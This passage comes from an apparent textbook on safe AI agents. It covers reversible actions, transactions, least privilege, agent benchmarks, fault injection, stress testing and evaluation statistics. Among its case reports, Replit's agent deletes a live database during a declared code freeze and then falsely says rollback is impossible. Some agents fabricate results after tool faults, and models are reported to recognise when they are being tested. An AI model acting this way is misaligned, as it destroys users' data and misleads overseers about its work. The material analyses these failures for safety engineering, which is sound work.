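The order of the responses matters at least as much as the choice between them. Inspecting the folders comes first because it takes seconds, and here it shows that the wards are using one of them. But many servers do not reliably record when somebody last read a file, so an old date may be weak evidence that the file is unused, and opening every file would slow down a server that is already under strain.

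The assistant then asks its question. While it waits, it deletes 6 GB of files that already have copies in the archive, which gives it another 30 minutes. It can copy *exports_old* to the second disk, which takes 30 minutes for 180 GB at 100 MB a second. It should not move the folder to a trash folder, the usual way to make a deletion reversible, because that would leave the files on the same disk and free no space.

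The assistant can start copying before the technician answers, and only has to wait for the answer before deleting the originals. If the answer is "no, leave that one", it can stop at any point and the originals are still there. Deleting each file as soon as it is copied would free space sooner, but stopping partway would then leave the folder split across two disks.

If the technician has not replied once the copy is complete, the assistant pages the administrator. If nobody answers, it has to choose between deleting originals that it has copied and letting the disk fill. Deleting them seems better, because somebody can copy them back in half an hour and the wards cannot save notes to a full disk. But the hospital should decide before an outage whether the assistant may do this, because an assistant that acts without permission is a hazard even if it guesses right.

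### Ambiguity without an attacker

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests how agents handle requests of this kind. Agents carry out its 496 tasks with working tools, in isolated containers containing files, inboxes and simulated bank accounts. Most tasks involve an attacker, but in 55, which the paper calls intrinsic failures, an ordinary user makes an innocent request and the situation makes the obvious shortcut dangerous. The target may be unclear, the records may be out of date or contradictory, a long document may contain private details, the user may be in a hurry, or the action may be irreversible. The tasks cover messages, calendars, files, databases, system administration and social media.

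A safe agent first checks the relevant files or records and finds the problem. It then narrows the task, leaves out private information, asks a question or refuses the destructive option. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the full record of the agent's actions and their effects and grades the outcome from 0 to 1. A grade of 0.5 or less counts as unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks out of 55 |
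|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 29.1% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9% | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.4% | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 36.4% | 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.3% | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.1% | 27 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.9% | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.0% | 33 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.8% | 34 |

The average across the models is 41%. When an attacker hid instructions in emails, web pages or other content that the agent had to read, the average was 9%. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that dealing with attackers is not enough to make an agent safe, because the agent can still make mistakes of its own, such as deleting the wrong folder.

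Fifty-five tasks are too few to rank models with similar results, although the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. With 11 unsafe outcomes, Claude Opus 4.6's true unsafe rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, a range that includes the results for GLM-5 and GPT-5.4. The best model was also the judge. Li and colleagues chose it because its grades were the most stable and the closest to people's in a small pilot, but it may still favour its own way of working. All 12 models date from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones may well do better.

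### Two deleted databases

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr reported that after nine days and more than 100 hours of work on an app, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It also reported that it had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent so, including eleven warnings in capital letters. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) also reports that the deletion happened during a freeze.

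According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands in response to a set of database queries that came back empty. It could run them because the app used the same database for experiments and real customers. SaaStr had not realised this and accepts some of the blame for it.

The agent then falsely told SaaStr that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes, and SaaStr recovered its data. But Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, seems to have believed the agent at first, which meant relying on the component that had just failed for information about the safety mechanism. SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery.

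Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent confined to the development database by default. The company also promised one-click restoration, gave the agent access to the platform's documentation, and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that any of these measures would enforce a code freeze.

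The second case began when someone stopped an agent. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, described it in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages.

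1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing servers and databases as if they did not exist and began to create new ones.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some of them.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. It began to do so one at a time.
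4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent ran into difficulty with the individual deletions and proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

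The command deleted the course platform's servers, network, database and automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Cancelling the first command was the right decision, and the mistake had not yet damaged anything. The damage came from the attempt to clean up the half-finished job. The scope of "terraform destroy" depended on a file whose contents changed between the plan to remove duplicates and the command that carried it out.

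Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he declined because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent also contributed to the loss by swapping the state file and choosing the broader command. Both accounts come from the people who lost their data, so they are detailed but not neutral.

### Building tasks that can stop safely

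Neither agent malfunctioned in a way that a monitor could have caught by watching for crashes or strange output, so the protection had to come from the surrounding system.

#### Reversible actions and checkpoints

Making an action reversible changes what an assistant should do when it is unsure. Let *p* be the chance that it has misunderstood the request, *L* the cost of acting on the misunderstanding and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when:

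*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong folder, and recreating the files would take 40 hours. The expected loss is two hours, so a question that takes five minutes is worth asking. If somebody can restore the files in half an hour, the expected loss drops to a minute and a half, and the assistant should proceed without asking. Good backups therefore reduce interruptions as well as damage.

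One common form of reversible action is the soft delete, in which the system hides data immediately but erases it later. Railway, a cloud hosting company, extended this protection after an AI agent deleted a customer's live database in April 2026. According to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it ran a command that immediately erased the storage volume. A deletion made through Railway's website could have been undone within 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), announced the same 48-hour delay for delete commands sent by software. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

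A backup does not help if the command that deletes the live data can also delete the backup. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that one call could erase both the live data and the backups, which sat on the same volume. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, his system also builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works, because he had never fully tested a restoration before he needed one.

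A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole working state that the user can return to. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that include the code, files, conversation and connected databases. The databases matter because old code may not work with new data. But rolling back to a checkpoint also discards any good work done since, and it cannot undo an email or payment that has already been sent.

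#### Transactions

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. It is the standard way to prevent the clinic's half-moved calendar. The assistant opens a transaction, deletes the 400 old entries and writes the 400 new ones, but other users still see the old calendar until it commits the change. If someone presses stop after 150 entries, the database discards the uncommitted changes and the old calendar stays intact.

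A single commit works within one database. If the old and new calendars belong to different companies, no single commit covers both, so the assistant needs to write all the new entries and check them before deleting the old ones. If it stops partway, the duplicates are a nuisance, but no patient loses an appointment. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed at all, but delaying them by a few minutes gives the user some chance to cancel.

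#### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access that its current task requires. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it among an agent's basic components, along with rollback and channels through which people approve actions or take over. Railway offered login tokens restricted to one project, but the token that the agent found on the customer's computer gave access to the entire account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

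The hospital assistant would need permission to read both folders, write to the second disk and delete files from *exports_old* after verifying the copy. It would not need to delete anything in *exports/old* that night, and without permission to do so, it could not delete those files even if it misread the request.

#### Confirmation that names the target

Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for a person to type "yes", but Grigorev's setup approved commands automatically. Even a manual confirmation would have helped little if Grigorev had been asked only whether to remove the duplicates. It would have needed to show the actual targets, starting with a database that had been there for two and a half years. The assistant should also generate this list immediately before acting, because the situation may have changed since it made its plan.

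Confirmation requests lose their value when there are too many of them. Someone who approves 50 harmless steps an hour will probably approve a harmful one too, for the same reasons that people over-rely on advice. It makes sense to reserve these requests for actions that are irreversible or unusually large.

Xing and Lin suggest another kind of checkpoint, where the system tests a result before later steps rely on it. If the model's uncertainty is too high, the system calls a person or switches to a fallback. This is useful, but Grigorev's agent gave no sign of doubt when it proposed "terraform destroy", so the system should check irreversible actions however confident the model appears.

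#### Limits outside the model

SaaStr's eleven warnings were text in the agent's instructions. A model may follow such text nearly every time, but nothing forces it to. A read-only database account rejects a delete command whatever the model has concluded. Runtime assurance puts a verified shield between a robot's AI and its motors for the same reason.

External limits can interrupt a task at a bad moment. Li and colleagues ran the same attack tests on eight models in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall score was 59.0 in one framework and 43.8 in another. The researchers attribute part of the drop to stricter tool permissions, which made the model's exploratory commands fail earlier and left more tasks incomplete. Checking permissions before a task begins is therefore better than discovering halfway through that the next step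 is forbidden.

### Advice in an emergency

Nobody can undo advice once a patient has acted on it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent evaluation of its safety. The study, Ramaswamy and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 60 written cases from 21 fields of medicine and presented each under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses in total. Three doctors independently judged whether each case was non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency.

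ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies it assessed as less urgent than they were and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. It did well on the two urgency levels in between. The missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill a person who goes without insulin. In some emergencies, the assistant recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

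The scale partly explains this pattern. The only possible error on an emergency is to rate it too low, and the only possible error on a non-urgent case is to rate it too high, so an assistant that tends towards middling answers will make errors at both ends. One that told everybody to see a doctor in the next day or two would make roughly the same pattern of errors. The cases were also written descriptions rather than real patients, and 16 versions of one case provide less information than 16 different cases. Even so, it is unacceptable to tell someone with ketoacidosis to wait a day.

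In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 have an emergency and 600 have a non-urgent problem. At these two error rates, about 10 of the 20 would get advice that understates the emergency, and 390 of the 600 would be advised to seek care sooner than they need it. Making the assistant more cautious in all cases would reduce the first number and increase the second. To reduce both, the assistant has to separate emergencies from minor problems more reliably, which means better discrimination in the sense used for confidence scores.

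An assistant can help patients by stating its limits if it also tells them what to do. Doctors who are unsure often name the symptoms that mean a patient should go to hospital at once, such as confusion or trouble breathing. A general notice that the assistant may make mistakes does not help someone with those symptoms decide what to do.

### Assistants that move machines

When a general-purpose model controls a robot, the task completion rate does not measure how safely the failed attempts ended. A robot can fail harmlessly by putting down a box and waiting, or dangerously by falling down the stairs with it. A humanoid also cannot rely on an abrupt stop as its safe state, because it may be mid-step and will fall if its motors go limp.

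Anthropic found that how well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Anthropic concluded that current models could not control humanoids without such a controller. This arrangement is also safer, because the controller can keep the robot upright if the language model is slow or stops responding, provided the controller does not need constant instructions.

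### Too cautious or too bold

Li and colleagues did not grade usefulness on AgentCanary's 55 tasks without an attacker, so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on them. They did grade it on tasks with hidden instructions, corrupted memories or malicious add-ons. Across the 12 models, security and usefulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the safest models in this test did not get there by refusing more work. Usefulness counts towards the overall security score, which could inflate the correlation, but it is still about 0.93 when calculated with the scores for safe outcomes alone.

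Adding caution from outside had a clearer price. Li and colleagues tested a security filter called Shield on tasks with instructions hidden among ordinary content. It affected two of the models as follows:

| | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes without the filter | 9.4% | 24.9% |
| Unsafe outcomes with the filter | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| Tasks completed without the filter | 96.1% | 96.7% |
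| Tasks completed with the filter | 85.1% | 89.0% |

With the filter, GLM-5 completed 2.5 fewer tasks for each unsafe outcome avoided. Qwen3.5-397B, which had more unsafe outcomes to begin with, completed only about 0.8 fewer with the same filter.

These rates come from tasks that all contained an attack. If only one task in 100 did, and the filter blocked legitimate work at the same rate in the other 99, GLM-5 would lose about 250 completed tasks for every unsafe outcome avoided. That might be acceptable for an assistant with access to medication records, but hardly for one that sorts photographs. Designers could avoid much of this loss by applying the filter only to irreversible actions.

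## Testing how a system responds to unexpected inputs

Someone had to think of every trap in AgentCanary in advance, as with any test. This makes it harder to learn from tests how a system will handle surprises, because at least the tester already expects the inputs. If the test is public, developers will soon expect them too and may train the system on similar ones.

Testing is still worthwhile. Testers can try many kinds of input that the system's training did not include. They can use a program to search for inputs that cause failures, which sometimes finds situations nobody had considered. They can also test the fallback directly, using faults they have planned. For example, an engineer can disconnect a car's camera to check that the car still stops safely.

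Tests like these give engineers evidence of safety in a wider range of conditions, but they do not cover unexpected inputs that engineers neither sampled nor found by searching.

### The main methods

| Method | What testers vary | What they measure | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption and perturbation tests | The quality of ordinary inputs, for example with blur, noise or typing errors | How far accuracy falls as the inputs get worse | New situations, and errors that build up over time |
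| Metamorphic tests | An input, in a way that should have a known effect on the output | How often the output breaks the expected relation | Errors that are the same before and after the change |
| Fault injection | The working of a sensor, component or tool | Detection, fallback and recovery | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Scenario-based tests | The details of a described situation, such as speeds and distances | Collisions, near misses and broken rules | Situations outside the catalogue |
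| Closed-loop simulation | Anything the simulator can represent | The outcome of whole trips or tasks | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Track tests | Staged events around the real machine | Performance with real sensors, brakes and delays | Rare combinations, because each run is slow and expensive |
| Supervised field trials | Little on purpose, since the world supplies the variation | Failures and interventions in real use | Events too rare to happen during the trial |

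Corruption tests can reuse the original labels because the right answer stays the same. A photograph of a cyclist still shows a cyclist after someone adds fog to it. ImageNet-C, a test set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, contains photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Testers can also look for the small change that reduces the system's performance the most, which measures the worst case instead of the average one.

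A metamorphic test changes an input and checks whether the new output relates to the old one as it should, so it is useful when nobody knows the right answer. No doctor can state the perfect insulin dose for a particular night, but the recommended dose should stay the same if a tester converts every glucose reading from mg/dL to mmol/L and labels it correctly. It should also not rise if the readings fall and nothing else changes. A system that recommends "no change" for every patient would pass both tests, so metamorphic tests cannot replace tests with known answers.

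A scenario-based test starts from a description, such as "a car cuts in ahead", and varies details like the gap, the speeds and the road surface. Ten values for each of six details make a million versions, so testers have to sample them or search for the worst cases.

In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next. Open-loop replay needs fewer resources because it feeds the system a recording and compares its decisions with a human driver's. But if the human braked early, the recording shows a comfortable gap from then on, however late the system would have braked. In a dynamic environment, the simulated clock also has to run while the system computes. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026), GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed none of the time-sensitive tasks when its thinking used up simulated time, but 34.4% when its thinking took no simulated time.

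Track tests replace some of a simulator's assumptions with measurements. In the earlier braking example, half a second passed between the alarm and the start of braking, and engineers can check that figure on a track. Field trials add surprises that no tester invented, but when a supervisor intervenes, engineers can't see what would have happened otherwise. If a safety driver takes control two seconds before a possible collision, engineers have to simulate those two seconds to judge whether the car would have stopped.

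### Injecting faults

A fault injector sits between two parts of a system, such as a sensor and a controller, and alters what passes between them. The tester chooses the fault, when it starts, how long it lasts and whether it produces an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that changes one response an agent receives and keeps the rest the same, so that the tester can attribute any difference in the agent's behaviour to the fault.

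With language models, it takes repeated runs to show that a fault changed the outcome. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A difference between a single faulted run and a single clean run is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused it.

Test scores also depend on how many faults each task contains. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses fixed random seeds so that competing designs face matched faults, and it sets the probability of a fault per step rather than per task. If that probability is 0.3, a two-step task has a 51% chance of at least one fault and a five-step task has an 83% chance. Longer tasks will therefore score lower even if the agent handles each fault equally well.

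Some injected faults never take effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. One fault cut off part of the data a tool returned, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, there was nothing to cut. Kaynar and colleagues kept all these runs in their results, which probably makes the agents look slightly better than they were.

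### A test with a frozen data feed

The following fault-injection test for the insulin assistant uses invented numbers. A simulated patient's glucose reading arrives every five minutes. At minute 0, the fault injector freezes the reading at 6.2 mmol/L, but the timestamps keep advancing and no error message appears. The patient's actual glucose falls by 0.05 mmol/L every minute, reaching 3.9 at minute 46. Insulin already under the skin keeps working, so the pump has to stop at least 20 minutes before then, by minute 26.

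| Stage | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Detection | By minute 20, after four repeats of the same value, the assistant marks the readings as unreliable |
| Fallback | By minute 25, it stops the insulin, calls the nurse and reports the last reading it trusts |
| Outcome | The patient's actual glucose never falls below 3.9 |
| Recovery | After the feed returns at minute 40, it waits for three new readings and a matching finger-prick test, then restarts by minute 70 without using the frozen values or giving a catch-up dose |

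The outcome needs its own criterion because an assistant may avoid harm by luck, for example if it had already planned to reduce the dose.

The test also needs control runs in which the sensor works and the patient's glucose is steady. Without them, an assistant that raised an alarm every night would pass the detection test. If a healthy sensor repeats its last value one time in five, and these repeats are independent, four in a row will cause a false alarm every two or three days. False alarms will be more common on nights when glucose hardly changes, so designers may prefer to take a second measurement before waking anyone.

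If the assistant detects the frozen feed in 16 of 20 runs, carries out the fallback in 14 of those and recovers properly in 12, an overall pass rate of 60% would not show that half of the failures were missed detections. The four runs without detection also do not test the fallback, so the testers should trigger the alarm by hand and watch what the assistant does. They should then vary the fault, by freezing the feed at a low value or while glucose is rising, because an assistant tuned to this one case might fail every other test.

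Kraishan scored the stages separately for six models on 24 tasks. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but a wrong value in the normal format in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Versions of the models trained to reason noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions but changed their plans more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. The models are now old. Another language model judged whether each agent had noticed the fault, and its judgements matched a human coder's 85.9% of the time.

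Failures also differ in how safe they are. Kaynar and colleagues separated honest failures, in which the agent reported no result or said it could not get one, from fabrications, in which it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. When a tool returned incomplete data, 22.2% ended in honest failure and 38.3% in fabrication. One agent added up half the sales records and reported the result as total revenue. In a fail-safe test, an honest failure should usually count as a successful fallback if someone is available to act on it.

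If an agent acts on a frozen reading, testers also need to know what other evidence it had seen. A finger-prick result in the patient's record would have contradicted the reading, but the assistant would have seen it only by opening the record. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on a false value and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs. A mandatory check before acting is needed if the agent never looked, but an agent that ignores evidence it has seen needs to weigh it better.

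### Searching for rare failures

When testers choose faults by hand, they mostly find the failures they already suspected. Adaptive stress testing uses a program to look for others. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the other aircraft's movements, and learns by trial and error which sequences lead to a collision. If *p(xₜ)* is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, the program tries to:

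maximise Σ log *p(xₜ)* over all sequences that end in failure

The program looks for the most likely failure rather than the most dramatic one. A crash that requires one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000 ranks above a crash that requires three disturbances of 1 in 100 each, because the three together have a probability of 1 in a million. The program also gets partial credit for near misses, so it can improve before it has found any crash.

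When a search for failures finds one, engineers can study and fix that specific failure. The search does not measure how often the system fails overall, and a failure may exist even if the search finds none.

Importance sampling does estimate how often failures happen. It makes a dangerous event more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let *p(x)* be the probability of a run *x* in ordinary conditions and *q(x)* its probability in the test. Let *F(x)* be 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. The estimate from *n* runs is:

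estimated collision rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *F(xᵢ)* × *p(xᵢ)*/*q(xᵢ)*

For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 10,000. Engineers make this happen in half of the test runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, all after a pedestrian steps out, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 collision in 100,000 trips. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 collisions.

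The estimate depends on *p* being right. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The test must also include every kind of run that could end in a collision. If the car sometimes crashes on ice but the test has no ice, the estimate will omit those crashes, and the engineers will not be able to detect the omission from the test results.

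Long simulations are also difficult because the weights at each step multiply. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 0.95 or 1.05, the weight of the whole run can be anywhere from 0.006 to 131, and a few runs may dominate the estimate. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this problem in simulated traffic with a method they called dense reinforcement learning, which trained the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical moments. These vehicles drove normally except at selected moments, when they behaved dangerously, so most weights stayed at 1. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on physical tracks among simulated vehicles and claimed that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. That speed-up applies to estimating the crash rate in their traffic model, so how well the estimate matches real roads depends on how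 realistic the model is.

More recent work has extended automated search to language-model agents, for which nobody has a list of possible disturbances. AGNI, which Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, looks for assumptions in successful runs and breaks them:

1. A model completes a command-line task several times.
2. Another model lists what the successful runs took for granted, such as permission to write to a particular folder.
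3. The program changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false, but leaves the instructions and grading the same.
4. It keeps the new task only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds.

On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, so much of the difficulty was working out what was wrong.

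The size of the fall is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AGNI keeps only changes that harm the original solution. It also doesn't assign probabilities to the changes, which could be used to correct for this, as in importance sampling. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because Singh and colleagues used it to generate the tasks and kept only those it could solve at least once.

AGNI changes the environment before the task starts. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates events while the agent is working, such as another guest booking a hotel room just after the agent has confirmed that it is free. It also adapts the grading so that an agent can still pass after the environment has changed.

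### Whether the simulation is valid

A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors detect, how the machine moves or how other people behave. Such errors may have inflated the collision counts in the street simulations by Xu and colleagues. They matter more in automated search, because the search program may exploit a mistake in the simulator and report crashes that could never happen, while missing real ones that the simulator cannot produce.

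Engineers check a simulator's validity by running the same test in simulation and on a track. If the simulated car stops in 43 metres and the real one needs 46 on average, an alarm set at 45 metres is too late on a typical run, even though it worked every time in simulation. Engineers can also recreate recorded trips in the simulator, compare how closely simulated and real drivers cut in, and test whether the perception software misses the same pedestrians in artificial images as in real ones. Predicting the results of new track tests before running them is a stronger check, because engineers can adjust a simulator until it matches old data.

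A simulator and a test track could both produce failures in 2% of runs but for entirely different reasons, so a matching average failure rate is not enough to validate the simulator. Checking a simulator in dry daylight also does not establish that it is valid in snow. The hardest problem is that simulation is most useful for rare and dangerous events, which have the least real data to check it against.

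Software agents are easier to test realistically, because testers can give them real tools in an isolated environment. Kaynar and colleagues used real files, databases and permission errors. This made the faults realistic, but the tasks were still artificial and may not have resembled real work.

### Benchmarks that change during a task

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated tool malfunctions while an AI agent is partway through a task, such as looking up a share price and emailing the result. The tool returns either an error message or a wrong value in the normal format. The fault either persists or disappears when the agent calls the tool again. In three-quarters of the 400 basic tasks, the agent can reach the goal another way. In the rest, it should stop if the fault is permanent.

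Zhu and colleagues ran the faulted tasks once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover. These are the success rates of two of the nine models:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
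| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong value, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong value, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Without a warning, both models failed on more than 90% of the tasks with a temporary wrong value, even though a second call would have returned the right one. This may help explain why most agents coped well with broken tools in the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues, which used faults such as timeouts. ToolMaze success rates do not show whether the agent could have recognised each wrong value, the question He and colleagues raise.

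The warning's large effect suggests that the models can often check a result but usually do not. Kraishan found that adding an instruction to check every result did not improve detection, but tested only one pair of models. ToolMaze's warning also included recovery advice. A more targeted option is to attach a warning to the suspicious result. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested this on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, though most of the tasks still failed.

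*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models tasks in which a tool's reply left it unclear whether a key operation, such as a booking, had worked. The agents completed 67 of 180 tasks when the operation had worked, close to the 70 of 180 they completed under normal conditions, but 14 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again. Most of the successes therefore probably came from carrying on as if the operation had worked, which is dangerous if the operation is a payment or a dose of insulin.

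Other benchmarks change the data between working days. In *ClawMark* (2026), agents do office tasks lasting two to six simulated days. Overnight, new emails arrive and spreadsheets or calendars change, often without the agent being told. The best of seven models met every requirement in 20% of tasks. The models failed 56.5% of the checks on whether they had noticed an unannounced change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. On three-day tasks, six of the seven scored lower on the second day, when the first changes appeared, though the second day's work may also have been harder.

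The newest models have the same weakness. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, gave 20 models long series of tasks and let them keep notes from one task to the next. Between some tasks, but never during one, the researchers changed the environment without telling the models, for example by moving a directory.

| Model | Average score, without notes | Average score, with notes | First task after a change, with notes |
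|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |

Notes helped the agents a great deal but did harm when they were out of date. In a subset of cases where the notes had been correct before a change, they contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. It would be unacceptable for an insulin assistant to take four patients to learn that the ward had changed its insulin concentration.

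Robotics researchers have begun to build similar tests. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one benchmark that makes hidden changes to a scene, so the robot's stored information about it may be out of date, and another that scores safety separately from task success.

### Recognised, leaked and hidden tests

A test result is misleading if the system behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Fictional company names, suspiciously tidy files or a conveniently timed fault may reveal to the system that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Current models are much more capable and may well do better.

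An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, so testers have to measure whether it does. They can introduce the same fault in an obviously artificial setting and in a copy of a real workplace, then compare how often the agent checks its data. If the agent checks much more often in the artificial setting, the benchmark score overstates how careful it will be at work.

Public test sets can also leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. A model may then reproduce a remembered solution instead of working out what has gone wrong. Kraishan and Kaynar et al. both published full records of their agents' runs. Other researchers can use these records to check the results, but the records are also available for training.

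Training a model on similar tasks affects what its test score means, even without contamination. Yang and colleagues trained small models on 2,095 recorded runs in changing environments. After training, the smallest model's completion rate rose from 3.0% to 70.3% on a separate benchmark in which tools change in cost or stop working. This appears to be a real improvement, because the benchmark was not one of the training environments. But the training included changes of this general kind, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle other kinds.

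Testers can partly prevent developers from preparing for the tests by keeping some hazards secret. Hiding whole kinds of hazard works best, since a developer who has seen several frozen feeds will be ready for another. Suppose an assistant passes 95% of the published tests and 60% of the hidden ones. The gap suggests that it has learned the published hazards, unless the hidden ones are harder. Testers can check whether they are harder by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before either set existed. If it does equally well on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

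Hidden tests become less secret with use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can log them, and developers who submit one version after another can learn from the scores alone. Testers therefore have to keep replacing the hazards, and their imagination limits the ones they invent. Unpublished near misses from real operations are a better source, because nobody had to think of them in advance.

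## How much evidence shows that dangerous failures are rare

The number of trials in a test limits what a good result can show, however realistic the test is. Suppose the insulin assistant had handled the frozen glucose feed correctly in all 20 runs. An assistant that mishandles this fault 10% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of passing all 20.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

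(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

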